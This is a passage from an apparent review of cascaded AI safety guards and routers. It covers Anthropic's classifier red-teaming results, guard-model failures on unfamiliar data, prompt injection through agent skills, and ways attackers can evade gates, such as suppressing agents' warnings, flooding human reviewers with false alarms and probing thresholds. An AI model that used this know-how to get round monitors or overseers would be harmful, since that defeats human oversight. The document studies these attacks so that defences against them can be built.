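In the first 12 cascades, the saving came from the cheap model, and escalation slightly increased harm. These cascades differ only in their thresholds and two versions of the prompt, so they are close to a single result. The 0% figure also excludes one fold in which Meta-SecAlign was the honest baseline. Over all five folds, its harm rate was 1.3%, compared with 1.5% for the honest baseline.

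Escalation cut Command-R-plus's harm by 5.68 points and raised the share of tasks completed from 30% to 71%. So escalation can help a great deal when the cheap model is vulnerable. But the cascade's harm and cost alone don't show whether escalation helped, so an operator should also measure the cheap model on its own.

AgentDojo leaves little room for any router to improve safety. The safest configuration had a harm rate of 0.21%, and a perfect router would have reduced harm by less than two percentage points compared with the honest baseline. The router can't see the attack because it chooses a model before the agent reads the hidden instructions, so the study separately examines whether agents notice such instructions. The comparison of all 28 configurations covers only one of the benchmark's 15 families of attack.

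### How widely the result holds

Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison of baselines on every set of safety results that met rules they had set in advance. Their registered criterion required the hindsight baseline's advantage to be larger with groups held out than under random splits, with a 95% interval for the difference entirely above zero. Three of the seven test sets met this criterion. The figures below are for pairs of models, in percentage points of harm.

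| Test set | Advantage, random split | Advantage, groups held out | Met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, main data | 0.26 | 4.54 | Yes |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.36 | 0.76 | Yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.02 | 0.53 | Yes |
| HarmBench | 0.06 | 0.19 | No |
| HELM XSTest | 0.22 | 0.44 | No |
| HELM SimpleSafetyTests | 0.74 | 0.64 | No |
| XSTest, human labels | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |

On the last three sets, some models never gave a harmful response, so the choice of baseline could make little difference. HarmBench is a better counterexample because a perfect router would have cut harm by about 6 points, yet the hindsight advantage was tiny. On AIR-Bench, the predicted advantage was at least 2 points, and the measured advantage was about a quarter of that.

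The main result is thus the largest by far, and copyright requests account for much of it. Removing all 100 of them cut the difference between held-out and random splits from 4.1 points to 1.1. The size of the result also depends on which judge is used. With all 44 models and categories held out, the hindsight advantage was 11.3 points when either judge could mark a response as harmful, 9.2 under the Llama judge alone and 1.2 under the GPT judge alone. The router's 3.1-point lead over the honest baseline disappeared under the GPT judge. The direction of the shift effect was the same under both judges for pools of two, three and five.

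*False Floors* therefore makes a good case for choosing baselines without using the test answers, and for reporting results with categories held out. It is much weaker evidence about how many points harm would fall or rise for a particular operator.

### Routers that aim for accuracy

Most research on routers that try to give correct answers also finds that they do poorly on unfamiliar data. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost was ignored. *LLM Router* (2026) removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from the training data of six routers. Their accuracy on it fell by 6 to 26 percentage points, and their AUROC for predicting which models would succeed was only 0.54 to 0.64.

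Sorting requests by type of task may capture most of what a router can offer. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) found 29 questions out of 294 that the best single model got wrong in two repeated runs and another model got right. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task recovered 21 of the 29. It answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. Such a table is easy to inspect, but it has no entry for a type of task that nobody anticipated.

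Other results are less discouraging. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three unfamiliar tasks. The study's own router reached 66%, compared with 64.5% from always using the largest model, while two existing routers averaged 45% and 52%. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers models that read images, one router's combined score for accuracy and cost fell only from 73.3 to 68.9 on held-out datasets. Routers often perform poorly on unfamiliar requests, but how poorly varies with the router and the data.

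### Guard models on unfamiliar requests

Gates also do worse on kinds of request they weren't trained on, even though judging whether a request is harmful should carry over to new requests more easily than predicting which model will answer safely. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of ordinary requests, harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out one dataset at a time. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. With three other models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

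Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell on one dataset with an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, from 94.5% to 69.1%, when Fomin held it out of training.

On unfamiliar data, the probes wrongly flagged about 17% of ordinary business emails from the Enron collection and caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Their performance on a given dataset was also hard to predict. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the signals that identified each dataset. Their effects on average accuracy ranged from −1.75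 to +0.7 points.

A second stage with different training might catch some of these misses. At a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 65% of plain harmful requests and 60% of jailbreaks. LlamaGuard flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts and caught 97% of the plain harmful requests but only 29% of the jailbreaks. If the first stage escalates only the cases it is uncertain about, many of its misses could still never reach the second stage, as happened when GuardChain faced new attacks.

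Larger classifiers can also do worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. In the GuardChain study, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model caught 97% of familiar jailbreaks but only 66.5% of those from new sources. Training Gemma on a random mixture that included the new sources raised its F1 on them from 0.795 to 0.997. Much of that gain may come from memorization, since the mixture probably contained many of the test prompts.

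Guard models may also do well on public benchmarks because they have memorized them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models. All of them did worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, some dramatically. But the new prompts were also harder, since most were harmful requests disguised as professional or academic ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to memorization.

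**Changes in format.** A request can be unfamiliar because of the material around it. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that existing guard models were worse than general-purpose models at judging long records of agents' actions, and suggests that this is partly because most guard models were trained on short conversations. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

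*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless context changes guard models' verdicts. Five guard models classified 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search for related text. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. The passages changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so it missed over a fifth of all the harmful requests only when the passages were added. A single passage caused most of the effect. Longer reasoning and instructions about the added context each helped only slightly.

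Giving the second stage more context than the gate receives may help or hurt its accuracy. An earlier conversation may show why someone is asking about snake venom, but it may also cause errors in a classifier trained mostly on isolated requests. Operators therefore need to test the second stage with the full context it will receive.

### What carries over better

Some guards do well on unfamiliar benchmarks. *LPG* (2026) describes a guard model that reads a written policy along with each request. It scored 96.4 out of 100 on HarmBench and 84.1 on WildGuardTest, neither of which was used in its training. However, the researchers wrote the policies from each benchmark's own list of harm categories, so the model was given the categories it was tested on. An operator can write a policy for a new category only after someone has identified it. Similarly, the operator of Mo and colleagues' RouteGuard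 can add a specialist for a new threat without retraining the whole system, but has to know about the threat first.

How well a router handles new kinds of request may also depend on what it is trained to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes on some kinds of conversation and tested them on others. What the probes learned carried over almost fully for detecting high-stakes conversations, but less well for detecting harmful ones. A router that looks for high stakes might therefore miss fewer new kinds of harm, though it would escalate more harmless conversations.

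Sangfor's system looks for unfamiliar requests by measuring how far each conversation lies from the training data. It flags any that are farther away than 99% of training examples are from one another. It then groups similar conversations, and staff decide whether each group is a new category of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. This threshold would also flag about 1% of entirely familiar traffic, or 10,000 conversations in a million, so the grouping makes human review much more practical. The first users to ask for a new kind of harmful help may still get it, because the guardrail learns the category only after staff confirm it.

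## Red-team tests of Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Developers use red-teaming to prepare for attackers who deliberately try to get past a safeguard and try again after each refusal. They authorize people to attack the safeguard and record how often the attacks succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic's researchers published in January 2026, is the fullest report of such a test on a safeguard that escalates. The researchers built four versions of a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and red-teamers made almost 1.7 million attempts to get past them.

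### The earlier design

The safeguard's name comes from its "constitution", a set of plain-language rules from which Anthropic generates training examples. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. According to Anthropic, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refused conversations.

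Checking prompts and answers separately missed some harmful exchanges, because a prompt and an answer can each look harmless alone but be harmful together. The researchers tried a single "exchange classifier", which checks the user's prompt and then keeps checking the answer, together with the prompt, while the model writes it. This caught some of the missed exchanges but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model checked the answers. The researchers turned to escalation mainly to reduce that compute.

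### How the two stages work together

In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model screened every exchange and escalated about 10% to a classifier roughly three times its size. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. But the second-stage classifier was newer and would have used about three times less compute even if it had checked every exchange, so escalation accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. The small model used about 77% of the system's compute because it ran on all traffic. Screening 100 exchanges took as much compute as running the larger classifier on 33, and only about 10 were escalated.

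The final system's gate is a linear probe on the activations of the model that is answering. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

The probe scores every exchange as the model generates its answer. If the score rises above a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and the system combines the two scores:

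final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

Both scores are log-odds, so 0 means an even chance of harm. Suppose the probe gives the snake venom question a score of 1 (73%) and the classifier gives it −4 (about 2%). The final score is then −1.25 (about 22%). If the probe had given it a score of 4 (98%), the final score would be 0.4 (about 60%). The second stage can therefore clear an exchange when the probe's score is mildly suspicious, but it can't easily do so when that score is close to 100%.

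Because the probe keeps scoring throughout the answer, an exchange that begins with an innocent-looking request can still reach the second stage later.

The probe's threshold can be lower than if it refused everything it flagged, because a false alarm only uses some extra computation. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe had refused everything it escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges. The second check matters particularly for scientists, because the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

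### Training the probe

The probe can give a single token a misleadingly high score, which could be enough to interrupt a harmless answer. In training, the researchers therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so the average is high only when the evidence of harm persists. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

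The labels create another difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the answer before it is complete. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe something dangerous. An ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because half of the examples containing it have the label "harmful". The researchers instead multiply the loss at each token by a weight:

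weight at token t = exp(z at token t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Here z is the averaged score. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty.

For example, if an exchange's three scores are −3, −3 and 2, the last score gets about 98.7% of the weight. The table shows the loss for this exchange under each possible label.

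| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the researchers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

The probe's scores were right to stay low at first and rise when the harm appeared if the exchange is harmful, but if it is harmless, the high final score is a serious mistake that could block the user. Equal weights penalize the correct scores more heavily than the mistake, while the researchers' weights penalize the mistake more heavily.

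The researchers tested both changes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks they had kept out of training. The probe did best with both changes and worst with neither. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer of the model, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The true figure may be higher because the test counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, even after part of the dangerous answer has appeared.

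### Why the pair does better than either part

The probe and the Haiku classifier learned from similar examples, but the probe uses activations and the classifier uses text. Their scores on the recorded attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes.

Lower correlation helps because averaging cancels only the errors that two scores don't share. If both scores have errors of the same typical size and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that size. Averaging would reduce the error by only about 3% at a correlation of 0.9, but by about 19% at 0.3. These correlations are invented to illustrate why pairing a text classifier with a probe, which takes little compute, can work better than pairing it with another text classifier. In the researchers' tests, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through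 fewer attacks than either one alone, and fewer than the pair of text classifiers, which takes more compute.

The recorded attacks probably make the probe look somewhat better than it is. If the red-teamers were attacking text classifiers, as they were in the campaigns on the first three systems, they had no reason to look for inputs that would fool a probe. The researchers also chose the best weighting for each pair using the same attacks on which they compared the pairs, although weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked almost as well. A better test is to have people attack the complete system.

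### Results of the red-teaming

Participants in each campaign were given eight questions about weapons and asked to find one method that would make the model answer all of them in detail. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on at least six of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on all eight.

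Anthropic emphasizes broad attacks because of how it expects the models to be misused. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argues that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A trick that works once would be of limited use to that person. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure of this, and that its safeguards would reduce risk less if short interactions were enough.

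| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

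Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for either of the two-stage systems. An estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system uncovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

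Some successful attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tried two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers point out that this large difference suggests attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

The clearest result is that the final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

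The evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is much weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability. If the final system were exactly as easy to break per attempt as the earlier design, there would still be about a 15% chance that it would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two systems. The same calculation for the two cascades gives about 50%, so the red-teaming provides almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

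The evidence for judging inputs and outputs together is better. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three systems that do this, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design. If the three systems were as vulnerable as the earlier design, a difference at least this large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But all of these calculations treat attempts as independent, and a red-teamer's attempts usually build on one another, so the real uncertainty is greater.

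The final system refused 0.05% of exchanges, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's newer implementation of its 2025 design. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is measured from 0.38%, the rate in the original study of that design. The final system refused about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade without a probe. The eightfold saving seems worth that small increase, which may not be real because the researchers measured the systems in different periods.

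### Differences between the campaigns

Of the four systems, the earlier design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the difference in models hardly affects their comparison of the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The argument is less convincing for the final system, because its probe uses the protected model's activations, so changing the model also changes the safeguard.

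The researchers also changed the bounty rules for the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. These changes probably made participants more effective. The researchers also stopped counting attempts against participants' usage credits, which may have encouraged people to send many small variations of one idea. Such repetition would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts even if the system were no stronger. On the final system, participants made an attempt every 32 seconds of working time on average, so most attempts can't have been separate ideas.

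Red-teamers also made nearly three times as many attempts on the cascade without a probe as on the final system. Dividing the number of vulnerabilities by the number of attempts corrects for this only if later attempts are as likely to find a vulnerability as earlier ones. If participants need a long time to learn how a safeguard behaves, a shorter campaign will find fewer vulnerabilities per attempt.

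All of these results also come from one narrow domain, weapons of mass destruction. It suits this approach because the operator can write fairly specific rules and accept some refusals of legitimate science. The tests don't show how well the same design would detect fraud or harassment, where harmful and harmless requests may use the same words. They also don't cover Anthropic's later classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which the company set to a larger safety margin.

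### Stronger attackers than the bounty participants

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty program's count of zero universal jailbreaks for that version therefore depended on the participants as well as the safeguard. The study reports no equivalent success against the final system, but it doesn't say how much effort such experts spent on it.

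In an account of its work with the US and UK government institutes that test AI systems, Anthropic says it gave government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the system refused, so tests with this access can find weaknesses that a bounty program would take much longer to discover.

Later results suggest that human bounties can substantially underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of improving its internal red-teaming, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* noted that future attackers might be more sophisticated than those its existing methods could simulate. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October the company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with recent bounties on three generations of its biology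 classifiers. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions for each generation, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

These comparisons were on individual questions, so they don't show that the automated system found universal jailbreaks. They also concern bounties from April to September 2026, after the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Even so, 1,736 hours of human effort now looks like a less demanding test than it did in January.

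### Misses in real traffic

No one knows what share of harmful exchanges the final system misses in use. The researchers measured how much traffic it would refuse, but when harm is rare, that rate barely depends on how many harmful exchanges the system misses. Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful. A system that stops 95 of them and one that stops five would differ in their refusal rates by 0.009 percentage points. The red-team results don't provide the share of misses either, because they come from people working on eight known questions, not from the mix of harmful requests that real users send.

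An operator could estimate the miss rate by running slower, more thorough checks on a sample of past exchanges, including those the probe never escalated. In 2025, Anthropic described such offline monitoring as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had made this monitoring a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough", and it relied more on bounties and on searches of criminal forums and markets. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025. Its searches of private spaces hadn't found any either, though it acknowledges that they may not have reached the right places. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that red-teamers reported privately.

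The classifiers also don't run on all traffic, sometimes by design and sometimes by mistake. One large life sciences company, for example, could deliberately exempt up to 10,000 users. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biology classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, which was a mistake. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged exchanges, so reviewers received no sign that anything was wrong.

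Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming.

The eleven months include December 2025, when the researchers measured the final system's refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. They warn in their paper that infrastructure bugs can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, and recommend testing the whole system end to end. Anthropic's February report describes one such test, in which the company regularly sends identical prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to confirm that the classifiers block the same content on each. The gap on the contractor platforms continued for about two months after that report.

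## Can an attacker manipulate judgments of difficulty and risk?

A determined user can manipulate judgments of difficulty and risk, because a gate or router bases them on the content of the request, which the user chooses. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four routers that send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. What attackers might want from a gate, and the benefits and drawbacks of each defence, matter more to an operator than whether manipulation is possible.

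An attacker may have any of three aims:

- To make a risky request look safe, so that the gate doesn't escalate it or the router sends it to a model with weaker safeguards.
- To make harmless requests look risky, so that false alarms use up the second stage's capacity.
- To learn where the threshold lies, so that later requests can stay below it.

Montreuil lists similar aims for attacks on learning to defer: attackers may redirect cases to weaker decision-makers, inflate costs or overload human experts. The third aim mainly serves the other two. Every refusal, delay or change of model reveals a little about a fixed rule, and this leakage is part of the dispute over whether safeguards should be visible to users.

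### Overloading the reviewers

Suppose a company's reviewers can read 10,000 escalated cases a day and normally receive 8,000. An attacker then sends harmless requests that look risky, and the gate escalates 8,000 of them a day. The reviewers now receive 16,000 cases a day and leave 6,000 unread. If they pick cases at random, each ordinary case has a 37.5% chance of going unread. If they read the highest-scoring cases first, the attacker's requests may make up 8,000 of the 10,000 they read, leaving three quarters of the ordinary cases unread.

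The company could instead raise the threshold until the queue is small enough to handle. The gate would then let through harmful requests with moderate scores, which may be what the attacker wanted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same choices when AI agents produce more work than people can check: reviewers skim, queues stall, or teams weaken the gate.

Some queues are overloaded without any attacker. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Get Your Workload in Order* that staff at one hospital opened electronic patient records about 1.8 million times per workday. This triggered more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could investigate.

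Tired reviewers also make more mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, after which their reliability falls by two percentage points per case, to a minimum of 20%. An attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, a series of 50 gave the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When the gate escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but it succeeded 80% of the time with about 250.

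The simulation shows how flooding could work, but it doesn't measure how quickly real reviewers tire, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve. Turan also appears to have assumed that the gate always escalates the malicious action. In practice, the less sensitive gate would let some malicious actions through unread.

Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the load keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that a load growing at a compound rate eventually exceeds review capacity that grows linearly. For example, if the queue of 8,000 grows by 50% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays the overload by only about 1.7 years, however large the capacity already is. Limits that slow the queue's growth work better, such as a cap on how many cases one account can add, although an attacker with many accounts could get around that cap.

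### Calibration and chosen inputs

Good calibration on ordinary traffic does not show that a gate's scores will be accurate on requests an attacker has chosen. Suppose a gate gives 100,000 requests a score of 0.001 and 100 of them are harmful, so the gate is perfectly calibrated at that score. An attacker then finds a way to word harmful requests so that they also score 0.001, and sends 50 of them. All 50 are harmful, although a score of 0.001 means a one in a thousand chance of harm.

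The operator would hardly notice, because the share of harmful requests at that score rises only from 0.10% to 0.15%, which is too small a change to affect the usual calibration measures. But the number of harmful requests that get through rises by half. The conformal guarantees described earlier also no longer hold when an attacker chooses the requests.

Game theory suggests that attackers will look for these gaps. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who chooses what the classifier sees. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the attacker imitates only the kinds of normal behaviour that make the attack most rewarding. A defender who tests the classifier on normal behaviour is therefore also testing it on the behaviour that the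 attacker imitates.

### Four attackers in *False Floors*

How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows and can do. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina define four attackers, none of whom can see a model's weights or activations.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| A1, steering | Forces a share of requests onto a cascade's cheap model | The routing rule, but not the content of the attack |
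| A2, hindsight | Picks the attack wording that a model flagged least often, after all the tests | Every test result |
| A3, general | Picks one wording for all models using half of the test runs, then tries it on the rest | Results from the first half, but not which model will answer |
| A4, targeted | Does the same separately for each model | Results from the first half, and which model will answer |

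A1 acts before the router chooses a model, while the other three act afterwards, through hidden instructions in material the agent reads as it works. A router that resists A1 may therefore offer no protection against the others. A2 relies on hindsight, which no real attacker has, so its results only set an upper limit for A3 and A4.

A3's attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time, no better than the 70.3% for the wording used most often in the data. A4's succeeded 80.6% of the time, though the gain shrank to between 2 and 15 percentage points once the two sets of runs were matched, and the 2-point gain could be due to chance. A4 also made one model much less likely to notice the attack, as described below. An operator who had tested only against A3 would have missed this. The result also gives operators a reason not to reveal which model is answering, though users have a legitimate interest in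 knowing.

Bhatti and Vaddina worked out the consequences of A1's attack without carrying it out. If an attacker could force every request onto the cheap model, the harm rate would equal that model's own. This rate varied widely between the cheap models in the earlier AgentDojo cascades.

### A warning sign that attackers can suppress

A2, A3 and A4 were tested on recorded runs in which AI agents encountered malicious instructions hidden in "skills", add-on packages that agents load for particular tasks. Harm occurred in 0.4% of the runs where the agent flagged the instructions as suspicious and in 63% of the runs where it did not.

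The agent's own warning is a less reliable basis for escalation than these figures suggest, because the attacker chooses the content that the agent has to recognize. A4 lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 flagged the instructions from 0.226 to 0.030 by choosing among wordings already in the data. A separate check based on a fixed word list confirmed the drop. No other model's rate fell, but this is weak evidence of resistance, because each of the other models already flagged the comparison wording less often than any other wording.

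The gap between 0.4% and 63% may also be somewhat exaggerated, because one automated judge decided in a single call both whether the agent had flagged the instructions and whether the attack had succeeded. The runs cover only one kind of harm, data theft.

Bhatti and Vaddina then calculated what would happen if a system acted on these warnings. Blocking flagged runs would prevent almost no harm, because only one of the 269 flagged runs caused any. The alternative is to escalate the task to a fallback model whenever the agent gives no warning. Two of the five models never flagged anything and a third did so in only 2 of 420 runs, so this rule sent 94% to 98% of tasks to the fallback. The system's safety then depended almost entirely on how well the fallback resisted the attack.

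As a result, the attack that suppressed warnings surprisingly reduced the system's overall harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points. In an invented example of how this can happen, an agent flags the old wording 23% of the time and the new wording 3% of the time. Flagged runs do no harm, and the fallback handles the rest.

| Fallback's harm rate | Overall harm, old wording | Overall harm, new wording |
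|---|---|---|
| 30% with the old wording, 10% with the new | 23% | 10% |
| 30% with both | 23% | 29% |

In the actual data, one fallback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted every wording except the old one. When Bhatti and Vaddina removed this model, the same attack increased harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. Measuring how often an agent detects attacks therefore can't show whether the whole system is safe, and the operator also has to test the fallback against the wordings that get past the agent. These calculations combine separate recorded runs and assume that the system receives any warning before the agent acts, so a live system could behave differently.

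Bhatti and Vaddina recommend enforcing rules on an agent's actions from outside the agent, where injected text can't change the rules, but they haven't tested this design. No attacks succeeded under four policies, including one that denied network access, in 130 runs each. However, there was no sign that anything enforced these policies, and the agents may have just read them and declined. Only 10 of the 130 runs had a properly matched comparison, so the true attack success rate could be as high as 31%.

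### Detecting manipulated requests

RerouteGuard is a filter that checks each request for signs of manipulation before it reaches the router. It pairs the request with four ordinary ones from its training data, and a small language model judges whether the two requests in each pair are of the same kind. The filter blocks the new request if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation. The comparisons seem to matter, since a version that judged each request by itself wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

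In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the filter detected nearly all manipulated requests and took about 0.009 seconds per request. Llama Guard, which screens for harmful content, did no better than chance, because a manipulated request can be harmless in itself.

The filter also flags some honest requests. The study gives an average false-positive rate of under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another, and the filter was 96% accurate on difficult but honest questions. If one request in 10,000 were manipulated, a filter that caught every manipulated request but had a 2.5% false-positive rate would still raise about 250 false alarms for every real detection. Blocking every flagged request, as RerouteGuard does, would be hard to justify, and sending them to a second check would be more reasonable.

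Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the filter. Attackers who could see only its scores never succeeded, but those with full access to its internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. An operator who uses a published guard model as a gate gives attackers full access to that model's internals.

This evidence applies less directly to safety screening, because the tests of the filter as a defence used simple questions pushed towards the expensive model, which wastes money, rather than harmful requests pushed towards a less careful one. The manipulated requests in training and testing also came from the same three methods, so the results don't show how well the filter would detect requests manipulated by a new method.

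### Training the handover rule to resist small changes

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, build resistance into the handover rule itself. For each training example, their method considers every version of the input within a fixed distance of the original. It finds the version that most changes the rule's preferences among the decision-makers, then adds a penalty proportional to that change:

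loss = ordinary handover loss + ν × (largest change in preferences within the permitted distance)

A larger ν makes the rule steadier but less responsive to real differences between cases. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimizing a loss from this family also leads to the best handover rule for the worst permitted change. This is a consistency guarantee of the kind described in the theory section.

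The table shows accuracy on a standard collection of images in 100 classes, with three simulated experts, one of them weak.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that diverts cases from the best decision-maker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 5.8 points and raises it under the first attack by 32.6 points. If all errors are equally bad, it is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 15% of images. If they alter one in 10,000, an error on an altered image has to be about 1,800 times as bad as an ordinary error, which isn't absurd for weapons requests. The loss on ordinary inputs was also much smaller in the other experiments, with half a point lost in object detection and no measurable loss in predicting house prices.

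The guarantee covers only changes within the permitted distance. This limit makes sense for images, where a small change to the pixels leaves the content the same. But a user can completely rewrite a request and still want the same thing, and no small numerical distance covers such a rewrite. The method also assumes that the change affects only the handover rule and that the decision-makers judge the case as well as before. A disguise that defeats the handover rule may well mislead the decision-makers too.

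### Checks that make different mistakes

A second check helps most against disguised requests if it makes different mistakes from the first, but using a different method doesn't guarantee that. Zhang and colleagues tested a vote among all four of their routers, which included a small text classifier, a similarity search and a fine-tuned language model, and attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The routers were all designed to predict the same thing from the same text, and the same manipulations worked on all of them. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier is more promising because the two use different evidence, although the red-teaming couldn't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

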